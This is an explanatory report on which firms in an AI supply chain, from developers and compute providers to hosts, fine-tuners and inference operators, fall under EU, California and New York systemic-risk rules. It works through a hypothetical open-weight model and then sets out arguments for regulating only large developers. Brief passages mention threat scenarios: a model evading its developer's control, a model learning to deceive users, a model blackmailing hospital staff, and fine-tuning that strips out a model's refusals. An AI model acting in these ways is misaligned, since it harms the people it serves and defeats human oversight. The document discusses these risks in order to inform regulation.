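# Which AI actors should fall under systemic-risk rules

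## The firms between a trained model and its users

Systemic-risk rules for artificial intelligence are laws that put extra duties on firms whose AI could do serious harm far beyond their customers. The European Union, California and New York have passed such rules since 2024, and most of the duties fall on the company that trains a model. Several other firms usually operate between that company and the public. Some rent out the computers, some store the finished model for download, and others adapt it or run it. Legislators and scholars disagree about whether the rules should also cover these firms, and about whether coverage should depend on a firm's activities or its legal status.

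This section uses a hypothetical open-weight model to show who the firms are. Anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Its size is given in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that chips performed to create it.

| Firm | Kind of firm | Part in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Developer | Trains an open-weight model outside the EU with 4×10^25 FLOP |
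| F | Compute provider | Rents A the chips for the training run |
| C | Host | Stores the weights and lets anyone download them |
| B | Customer and downstream modifier | Trains the model further for its own purposes, with 10^21 FLOP |
| D | Fine-tuning service | Supplies the machines and software for B's training |
| E | Inference operator | Runs B's version for 20 million people |

A has a contract with F, and B has contracts with D and E. The only links between A and B are a download and a licence text, so A may never learn that B or E exists.

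### Training, fine-tuning and inference

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a procedure for combining them with a piece of text. Training sets these numbers. The developer starts with random values, has the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction. Suppose A's model has 400 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Then 4×10^25 FLOP is enough to train it on about 17 trillion tokens of text. If each rented chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips need nearly four months.

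Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to a finished model, with a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as a hospital's letters or a company's support transcripts. B used 10^21 FLOP, one forty-thousandth of what A used. That is enough to train on roughly 400 million tokens, and would take 64 of the same chips about eleven hours. Even with this little compute, fine-tuning can change what a model is good at and which requests it refuses.

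During inference, the model answers queries while its parameters stay fixed. It only has to make predictions, so the computation falls to two operations per parameter per token. But the total grows with use. If each of E's 20 million users goes through 2,000 tokens a day, E uses as much computation every 45 minutes as B used for its entire fine-tuning run, and after almost three and a half years it has used as much as A's training run. The chip industry now treats training and inference as separate markets. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Google introduced one chip for large-scale training and another for inference in April. Inference is also getting cheaper to buy. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that, according to Nvidia's finance chief Colette Kress, token prices have fallen nearly 60 percent since May.

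By these figures, a law based on training FLOP would easily cover A but hardly cover B, and E has no training FLOP to count. Yet B's eleven hours may affect how the model behaves towards E's users more than any eleven hours of A's four months.

### What each firm can see and what it can stop

Until release, developer A knows more about its model than anyone else. It knows what text went into the model, can test for dangerous abilities, and can delay or cancel publication. It loses most of this advantage on release. As Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* explains, open-weight models let people customise the underlying model and run it on their own infrastructure, unlike the closed systems that OpenAI and Anthropic offer. The developer of a closed model can usually watch how customers use it and can withdraw it. A can publish a corrected version, but it cannot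 recall copies of the old one.

Compute provider F knows who is paying, how many chips the customer holds and for how long, and how much power and network traffic they use. From this it can calculate an upper limit on the job's total FLOP. F does not ordinarily read the customer's code or data, and contracts and encryption may prevent it from doing so, so it has to infer whether a large job is AI training or a climate simulation. It tends to know its large customers because such rentals can last for years; Observer mentions multiyear contracts for Nvidia's older Hopper chips that customers are now renewing at up to twice the original rate. F can stop A's training run at any time, but it cannot stop A from using the model once A has copied the weights elsewhere.

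Host C holds the model itself but knows almost nothing about its use. It can scan, load and test the file, and it keeps records of visitors. Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA, Hugging Face a lancé un redoutable* describes Nightwatch, a monitoring service from Hugging Face, the best-known host of open models. In one of the company's published examples, someone made a private dataset public from an address in Singapore eight minutes after the same account had logged in from Paris, and the first outside download followed four minutes later. In another, a suspicious user of an access key viewed 60 private repositories and copied 22 of them. So a host can log accounts, addresses and downloads to the minute. However, Nightwatch is a paid product that monitors the staff accounts of the businesses that buy it, so it is poor evidence that anyone studies what strangers do with public models.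 C can take A's model down or restrict access to it, but copies already downloaded or stored on other hosts will still work.

Fine-tuning service D can see B's work more closely still. B uploads its training examples to D's machines, which produce the altered model, so D can inspect the examples, test the result and refuse the job. D may still misjudge the job, because it can't directly observe B's purpose. B can also avoid using D. With some engineering skill, it can download the weights from C, rent 64 chips and do the fine-tuning itself. The compute provider would then see only a small, unremarkable bill.

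Inference operator E is the only firm in the chain that deals directly with users. It has the questions, the answers and the account behind each, and can notice a pattern developing over weeks, unless it has designed its service not to keep or read this data. It can filter an answer, suspend a user or replace the model for all 20 million people within minutes. But E may not know what A's tests found or what B's examples contained. It also cannot do anything about a person who runs the same weights on private machines and so acts as their own inference operator.

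No firm in the invented chain has both full knowledge and full control. Lawyers call this the problem of many hands. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) discusses it in connection with the EU's AI Act. According to the paper, the Act rests on a tacit assumption that lawmakers can divide responsibility among clearly separate roles. That assumption may work for conventional AI, the paper argues, but it becomes brittle with agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, because agents widen the gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers each know. The invented chain has such gaps even though it contains no agent.

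### One firm in several roles

A large firm often fills several of the six lettered roles. Google is a developer because it trains the Gemini models, and a compute provider because, as Observer notes, it sells cloud customers time on chips it designed. Its consumer services also make it an inference operator. Microsoft rents out computing through Azure, trains models in-house and, according to Shivam, uses its own inference chip for its Copilot assistant. Amazon, which owns another large cloud, has released an open-weight model.

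A model's developer is usually also its inference operator, but these can be different companies even when nobody has published the model's weights. For example, Apple announced in January 2026 that it would base its future models on Google's Gemini, while Shivam reports that Apple will continue to operate its own devices and private cloud.

Nvidia is currently the most complicated case. Its main business, selling chips, is upstream of the whole chain, and a chip seller ordinarily sees less of a training run than the firm that rents the chips out. But Nvidia also trains open-weight models and, according to Observer, finances some of the compute providers that buy from it. Mint reports that Nvidia has committed more than $100 billion over five years to data centres and cloud computing for its own use, and expects a growing part of this to go towards training open models. On 3 September 2026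 Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. According to the announcement, Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, over 3 million models and more than 200,000 client companies, and Nvidia is its largest contributor of open models.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed as of early December, according to Clubic. Shivam gives the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date, subject to regulatory approval. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports, citing two unnamed people, that US Department of Justice officials have asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI". The inquiry concerns competition and is not a finding of wrongdoing. The purchase also matters for safety because, if the deal closes, the company that decides which models to remove from the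 platform will also be the platform's largest supplier of models. Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia chips, which addresses concerns about competition better than concerns about dangerous uploads.

### Three meanings of systemic risk

Whether systemic-risk rules should cover a firm like C or E depends a good deal on what "systemic risk" means, and the definition varies across laws and literatures.

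Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and a neighbouring definition ties those capabilities to the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the firms and products that build on the models.

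The scope of the Act's definition of systemic risk depends on how the word "specific" is read. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) consider three readings. If it refers to a whole category of harm, such as cyberattacks, almost nothing qualifies, since older models can assist with cyberattacks too. If the capability only has to be present in advanced models, nearly everything qualifies, including ordinary text generation. They reluctantly settle on a middle reading, under which a risk is systemic when the most advanced models make it markedly greater than older ones do. A harm equally likely from old and new models therefore falls outside the definition, however large it is. Hacker and colleagues consider this a mistake in the law and give mass discrimination as one example. They grant that a recital to the Act describes systemic risks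 as growing with capability, which fits the middle reading.

Finance has an older notion of systemic risk that does not depend on advanced technology. The EU regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board defines the risk as a disruption of the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. Hacker and colleagues also quote a widely cited definition by Kaufman and Scott, which concerns the breakdown of an entire system rather than its parts. The classic case is the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures brought down other banks. An institution is dangerous in this sense when many others depend on it. If payroll offices and clinics are among inference operator E's 20 million users, one outage or consistent error would affect all of them at once, even if the model were mediocre.

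American state laws use a third concept, "catastrophic risk." California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several listed dangers, including expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act also defines the risk by casualties and dollar damage. Neither definition requires spread or dependence, so one person with a downloaded copy would be enough to meet it.

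In practice, the European meaning has moved closer to the Californian one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, specifies four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The first three have close counterparts in SB 53.

People who agree that systemically risky firms should be regulated can have entirely different firms in mind, partly because they mean different things by "systemic risk". Someone who fears a catastrophe will look first at A, which creates the dangerous ability, and then at anyone who could remove the model's refusals or stop a single malicious user. Someone who thinks like a bank supervisor will look at E, at F if many services run on its machines, and at C if thousands of companies get their models from it.

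### Triggers, duties and designation

A trigger is a fact that brings a firm, a model or an activity under a rule, and a duty is what the rule then requires somebody to do. Under the AI Act, A's training run is a trigger because it is four times the size above which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks falls on A as the model's provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a model and places it on the market under its own name. Here the trigger and the duty apply to the same company, but a legislature could separate them. For example, the size of A's training run could trigger a duty on F to check who its customer is, or the number of E's users could trigger a duty on A to hand over its test results.

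An authority can also designate a firm, model or service, which means formally deciding that it falls under stricter rules. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Designation is slower and easier to contest than a fixed numerical threshold, because the authority has to give reasons. It can also cover an important model that falls below the threshold.

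Hacker and colleagues want the AI Act to separate its definition of systemic risk from its criteria for which models carry the extra duties. Those criteria could be training FLOP, benchmark scores, release date or company size, and they could be chosen for practical reasons, such as sparing small firms or making it clear who is covered. On that view, leaving E out of a rule is a decision about where to direct a regulator's effort, not a finding that E is harmless.

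## Whom European and American rules reach today

The EU's AI Act puts its systemic-risk duties only on providers of general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 3(3), a provider is a person, company or public body that develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no change to this definition.

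Developer A fits the definition as soon as its model is available in the EU. The developer trained it elsewhere, but Article 2 covers providers in any country. "Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time. The examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a download, a cloud service, a mobile app, a copy on a customer's own machines and an API (a connection through which other software sends the model queries). A model used only inside the company also counts if the company needs it to provide a service to others.

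In one of the Commission's examples, which matches the relationship between A and C almost exactly, a firm develops a model and uploads it to an online repository that another firm hosts. The Commission treats the uploader as the provider, so C is not the provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, is unlikely to act against C.

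### Roles for systems and roles for models

A host might still have duties in another role. The AI Act covers importers and distributors, as product law usually does. However, the Act distinguishes models from AI systems. According to the European Commission's Q&A on the Act, a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

Article 3 defines most roles only for AI systems, not for models. An importer places a system on the EU market under the name of a firm from outside the EU. A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes a system available. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The only roles that apply to a model on its own are the provider and the representative that a non-EU provider appoints in the EU.

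The Act has a term for C's activity but attaches no role to it when C supplies a model. Article 3(10) defines "making available on the market" as supplying a system or a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, which fairly describes what a commercial host does with A's weights. But the definition of a distributor, in Article 3(7), mentions only systems. C could be a distributor of complete applications if it also hosts those. However, the Act's duties on distributors concern high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

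Inference operator E's duties depend on what it sells. If it offers B's version of the model as a chatbot under its own name, E is the provider of an AI system and must tell users that they are dealing with a machine and mark generated content so that software can detect it. These duties are about honesty towards users and the public, and do not require E to test the model for dangerous abilities or watch for customers planning cyberattacks.

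E might instead sell raw access through an API and leave its customers to build the interface. It would then arguably supply only a model, which A has already placed on the market, so E would have no role under the Act even if its customers' apps reached the same 20 million people. The customers would be the system providers, and each might be quite small.

Compute provider F supplies neither a model nor a system. Fine-tuning service D comes closer to supplying a model, because its machines produce an altered one. But when one firm develops a model for another, the Commission's guidelines treat the firm that orders the model and places it on the market as the provider. By the same logic, even a very large fine-tuning job on D's machines would make D's customer, B, a provider and leave D outside the rules.

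### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

Providing a general-purpose model brings fairly modest duties in itself. The provider must document the model for regulators and for firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

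The systemic-risk duties begin at a much higher level. Article 51 classifies a model as one with systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of what A used.

Under the annex to the guidelines, the count generally includes all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This covers the main training run, the developer's own fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer later throws away. It leaves out safety tests and failed experiments. Ordinary use of a finished model adds nothing to its capabilities, so E's computation does not count either.

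Developers such as A reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate their total training compute before the main run starts. If the estimate is over the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent in the estimate, which would not change whether A is over the threshold.

A may argue in its notification that the model is not among the most advanced and should be exempt from the stricter rules. This argument could realistically succeed for a model somewhat above the threshold. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a standard that moves as capabilities increase, while the 10^25 threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it. The Commission will therefore look at how far the model exceeds the threshold and at its benchmark results. But A has to supply the evidence and must comply with the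 stricter rules while the Commission considers the argument. A also cannot rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with effective safeguards still poses a systemic risk that its provider must keep managing.

### Designation and the number of users

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training computation, the kinds of input and output, and the results of capability tests. The model's autonomy and the tools it can use also count, and the Commission has suggested that these could be decisive for models that power AI agents.

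The last criteria in Annex XIII concern reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The number of registered end-users is a separate criterion. According to recital 111 to the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Commission should assess the criteria as a whole, so having 10,000 business users does not by itself determine whether a model is classified as having systemic risk.

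Suppose A had trained its model with only 5×10^24 FLOP, half the threshold. The Commission could still designate the model, partly because of E's 20 million users. The resulting duties would fall on A, as the model's provider. A would have to assess the risks of E's service, which it might never have heard of, while E would have no new duties.

The registered-user test also suits closed services better than open-weight models. A company that sells access to its own model has a customer list, but A has none. C and E have registered users, but Annex XIII does not specify whether users registered with someone other than the provider count.

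Relying heavily on reach also raises a legal doubt. Under Hacker and colleagues' middle reading of the Act, a risk is systemic only if the most advanced models make it markedly worse. A mediocre model with many users seems unlikely to meet that definition, although the words "or an impact" in Article 51 seem to have been written for such a model.

The Commission could resolve some of these problems through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The Act lets it use them to adjust the 10^25 threshold, add benchmarks and revise the criteria in Annex XIII, but not to change the definition of a provider. To put systemic-risk duties on all hosts or inference operators, the Commission would have to ask the European Parliament and the member states to amend the Act.

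### What a systemic-risk provider must do

The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises the four duties that Article 55 adds to the ordinary ones. A must evaluate its model with recognised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

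The duty to assess risk covers risks that stem from the model's use. It lasts as long as the model is in use, because the Commission counts everything from the start of the main training run onwards as part of the model's life. But E holds much of the relevant information and Article 55 does not oblige E to share it, so A has to rely on public reports, its own experiments and whatever E volunteers.

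Publishing the weights does not reduce A's duties. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some of the documentation and from appointing an EU representative, but not if the model poses a systemic risk. Open release does make the security duty odd, because A must protect the weights from theft only until it makes them public.

The reference to physical infrastructure affects F indirectly. A rents its chips from F, so F controls the building, the machines and much of the network. In practice, A can meet the security duty only if F's security is good enough, so A would probably write the requirements into the rental contract. If F neglected them, A could sue F for breach of contract, but the Commission's case under Article 55 would be against A.

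### A developer that excludes the EU

A firm further down the chain sometimes becomes the provider of a model that somebody else trained. In one case described in the Commission's guidelines, a developer supplies a model to another firm outside the EU, which builds it into an AI system and sells the system in the EU. The original developer normally remains the model's provider. But if it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the Commission considers the firm that built the system to be the provider instead.

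If A's licence contains such an exclusion and E, established outside the EU, still offers its chatbot to Europeans, E becomes the provider of a model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP, with all the duties in Article 55. E can test the model because it has the weights, but it may find it much harder to describe training data it has never seen. If B sold the chatbot under its own name and only rented E's machines, B would probably be the provider.

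The Commission wants somebody to be responsible for every general-purpose model used in the EU, but its reading stretches the Act. Under Article 3(3), only those who develop a model or have it developed can be its provider, and E did neither. A court might accept the reading because the alternative would let developers escape the rules by adding a sentence to a licence. Or it might hold that the Commission cannot extend a definition through guidelines.

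It is also unclear how A could make the exclusion effective while publishing its weights. Under the guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market. The guidelines do not specify whether a prohibition in the licence is enough to exclude the EU if C still lets visitors there download the file. C's choice of whether to block European visitors could therefore affect whether A or E is responsible, though C has no duties itself.

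### The one-third rule for modified models

A firm can also become a provider by substantially changing an existing model. The Act does not specify how large the change must be. Under the general principle in the Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than one third as much computation as training the original model.

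For A's model, the threshold is a third of 4×10^25 FLOP, or about 1.3×10^25 FLOP. B used 10^21 FLOP, about 13,000 times less. Running continuously, B's 64 rented chips would take more than 16 years to reach the threshold, while A's 10,000 chips would take five and a half weeks.

If B does not know A's training compute and cannot estimate it, then for a model with systemic risk the Commission instead uses a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. B still falls short by a factor of more than 3,000. For a model like A's, this fallback is four times stricter than the normal rule, so a modifier that uses 5×10^24 FLOP is not a provider if A has published its training compute, but may become one if A has kept it secret.

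The Commission defends a relative threshold by arguing that training on the same amount of extra data takes more computation for a larger model. A fixed threshold would therefore treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. The Commission puts Article 55 duties on the modifier because it expects a modification above the threshold to change the systemic risk in ways the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen. It admits that few modifications may reach the threshold at present and calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

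If B does reach the threshold, its ordinary duties are limited to documenting its own changes and summarising the data it added. It does not have to reconstruct A's documentation. If A's model is a systemic-risk model, however, the Commission presumes that the modified version has high-impact capabilities too, so B would also have to notify the Commission and comply with Article 55.

A modifier could enter the systemic-risk class even if the original developer was never in it. If the original model was trained with 9×10^24 FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold, a modifier that adds 3.5×10^24 FLOP has used more than a third of the original amount and so becomes a provider. Under the counting rules in the annex, it must also include the computation used to produce the weights it started from, which brings its total to 1.25×10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

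The Commission has not been entirely consistent about modifications that use little computation but matter a great deal. Its guidelines treat using more than one third of the original computation as an indication that a modifier has become a provider, and require each case to be assessed individually. That leaves some room to argue that B is a provider if its eleven hours of fine-tuning removed the model's refusals and so changed its systemic risk significantly. In its FAQ, the Commission says more definitely that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third threshold. Neither document binds a court, but a firm in B's position will naturally rely on the FAQ. Critics of the rule object that computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is.

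A therefore probably remains responsible for systemic risk from B's version. The Commission argues that a developer cannot foresee the effects of very large modifications, which suggests that the developer should foresee those of smaller ones. Before publishing its model, A would have to consider how thousands of strangers might modify it with a few days of rented computing. A can test how easily fine-tuning removes the model's refusals and, if it is easy, publish a less capable model instead.

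### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the developer's fine-tuning and other material changes. The statute puts most duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

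Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large frontier developer must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize for the state its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

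California's rules for frontier developers don't apply to anyone in the example. A's 4×10^25 FLOP is below the 10^26 threshold, so A has no duties as a frontier developer there, even though it is subject to the EU's heaviest duties for models.

If A had used 2×10^26 FLOP, it would have been a frontier developer, and with enough revenue a large one. The other firms would still have been outside the law, because the definition requires the developer itself to use, or intend to use, enough computation to exceed the threshold. A's computation does not count toward B's total, and B's own 10^21 FLOP is 100,000 times below the threshold. E trains nothing, so it could have a billion users and $10 billion in revenue without becoming a frontier developer. F and C are outside for the same reason. D does run B's training, but at B's request and on a tiny scale, so it is outside too. SB 1047, an earlier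 Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have put duties on operators of large computing clusters, but SB 53 has no such provision.

If a company trains a model above the threshold and also owns a cloud or a model repository, all its revenue counts towards SB 53's $500 million test. The law's duties, however, apply only to the models the company trains. If Nvidia bought Hugging Face, the platform's revenue would count towards Nvidia's total, but SB 53 would not impose any duties on hosting other people's models.

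New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 based coverage partly on whether a developer had spent more than $100 million on computation to train its frontier models. The state amended the act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's. It now uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, a stricter deadline than California's. Since coverage also depends on training a frontier model, the act leaves out the same firms in the example.

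| Firm | AI Act rules for models | AI Act rules for systems | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, developer | Provider with systemic-risk duties, unless it clearly excludes the EU | None, unless it also offers an application | None; would need more than 10^26 FLOP |
| F, compute provider | None; A may pass on security terms by contract | None | None |
| C, host | None | Possibly a distributor, if it carries complete applications | None |
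| B, downstream modifier | None; would need about 1.3×10^25 FLOP | Depends on whether it uses or sells a system | None |
| D, fine-tuning service | None | None | None |
| E, inference operator | None, unless A excludes the EU and E sells a system there | Transparency duties if it offers a chatbot | None |

### Enforcement as of December 2026

The AI Act's duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a provider to reduce a risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that in serious cases the office can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

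By December the AI Office had held these powers for four months. It prefers to start with what it calls a technical compliance dialogue, in which it discusses its concerns with a provider before using formal powers. According to Wilson Sonsini, the office expects these dialogues to continue and perhaps intensify. Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so A's release date could matter as much as its FLOP count for now. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. Firms like C and E could use the list to check which of the models they handle are in this class.

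In California, only the attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, and only large frontier developers face its civil penalties for breaking the reporting and transparency rules. The maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones.

In the EU, the AI Office would supervise A in the example, and a national authority would supervise E. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and AI systems that come from the same provider as their underlying model. It also supervises AI systems inside the very large platforms and search engines that the EU has designated under a separate law. National authorities supervise most other systems. If A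 ran the chatbot itself, the AI Office could examine both the model and the chatbot. Because E runs it, the chatbot falls to the national authority, which for now is mainly concerned with whether E properly labels the chatbot and its output.

The Commission has opened a channel for complaints from companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. E could use it to report that A had withheld information about the model. A has no matching right to demand information about E's users.

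The split matters most if the AI Office decides that A's model is too dangerous to remain available. It can ask A to withdraw the model, but A cannot recall the copies that C and E hold. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models apply only to their providers, so it could not use those powers to order C to remove the file or E to stop running it.

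## The case for regulating large developers only

Some scholars and companies would apply systemic-risk rules only to the largest developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They want rules on the most advanced AI to apply to the few firms that spend enormous sums developing it, whichever models those firms produce.

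Ball and Ramakrishnan call this approach entity-based regulation. Coverage depends on the characteristics of the firm as a whole, and the duties can then extend to anything the firm does that creates risk. Model-based rules, by contrast, are triggered by a property of a model, such as its training FLOP, and use-based rules by what somebody does with a model, such as screening job applicants. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep some of both, so the "only" in this section's title overstates their position. But most of the federal proposals published in 2026 do cover only large developers, and their paper contains the best reasoning for that limit.

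### Training compute as a trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a model-based rule is SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a late amendment added a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. No research had found that models above this threshold were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws need rough proxies, but they think this one is bad and getting worse.

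In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Microsoft researchers estimated that o1-mini had 100 billion parameters, although that figure may be mistaken. At six operations per parameter per token, a model of that size would need about 167 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10^26 FLOP, ten times what developer A used, so SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

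Models like o1 also do better the longer they run on a question. That extra computation is inference, which a training threshold does not count. Noam Brown, a researcher at o1's developer, OpenAI, compared the gain to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. Even if his figure is too high, the same weights can be more or less capable depending on how many chips they run on. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not extend this point to inference operators, the firms that choose how long a model works on an answer and that may not be its developers.

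A threshold based on training computation also requires rules about what to count. When developers first proposed training budgets as a measure, about 99 percent of the computation went into the initial run on a large body of text. By mid-2025 observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent and expected the share to grow. Regulators would have to decide whether to include the computation that produced synthetic training data, a run that crashed and restarted, or an experimental technique that achieved nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect different states to decide differently, and developers to arrange their training to stay just under the threshold. Regulators would then spend their time auditing training records, with no gain in safety.

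Lawmakers can settle by rule some questions about what counts as training, as the European Commission's guidelines do for synthetic data and failed experiments. Other cases look harder. If a model keeps learning from its users, all of its ordinary operation might count as training. And if a covered model designs a successor that needs far less computation, someone has to decide whether the successor is covered too.

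A fixed threshold can also become too broad as cheaper chips let more firms cross it. This has happened more slowly than critics of SB 1047 feared. In its August 2026 legislative blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says that only the largest training runs reach 10^26 FLOP even now.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against using dangerous abilities themselves as the trigger for regulation. They say that experts still disagree about which abilities matter and how to measure them, and that a dangerous tendency may appear halfway through training, when it is hardest to detect. Such a trigger would also give developers a good reason not to look for dangerous tendencies, since finding one would bring them under the law. They think this would be especially harmful while the public depends on developers for most of what it knows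 about these risks.

### Rules on uses

Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of use-based regulation is HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025. It would have made developers, distributors and many business users write risk-management plans and impact assessments for any AI that materially affected people's access to jobs or services. On their reading, an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, or to draft the job description with a language model. A sensible court could have rejected this reading, but employers would have had to rely on that. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such paperwork to discourage the adoption of AI and to move decisions about it up to senior management. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that economies gain most from a general-purpose technology when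 many people experiment with it.

They also object that use-based rules come too late. If a model learns to deceive people during training, its users will rarely be able to tell, and they may be the people it deceives. Requiring a hospital to fill in a form makes little sense as a way to address the risk that a model will blackmail the hospital's staff.

This argument is strong against duties on ordinary customers but weaker against duties on an inference operator such as E, which sees all its users' queries and is much better placed than a hospital to notice that something has gone wrong. HB 1709 was also mainly about discrimination, so its defects are little evidence against a narrow duty on large inference operators to watch for cyberattacks.

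### Risks that belong to the firm

The paper's most original part concerns risks that no test of a single model would find. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent such sabotage. It might also use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, and the danger would then depend on the firm's strategies, staff and other software as well as on the model.

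Risk can also come from a combination of models. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer removes dangerous biological data from its most capable agent but keeps the data in a weaker model. The two may be unsafe together even if each is fairly safe alone. Dozens of small models working in parallel could also match a large one without any crossing a FLOP threshold.

Some supporters of regulating only large developers compare AI regulation with the regulation of drugs and banks. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank can make a safe product risky overnight by running itself badly, so American law supervises the bank itself. These supporters think frontier developers resemble banks, partly because attackers keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards.

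Supervising the firm also avoids arguments about when a model is new. Developers constantly adjust models, combine them and connect them to other software. If the law requires a report for each new model, lawmakers have to specify which of these changes make a model new. Under an entity-based rule, the developer could report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the systems it is training, storing or running, however it divides them into models. It could report separately before a decision that might greatly increase the risk.

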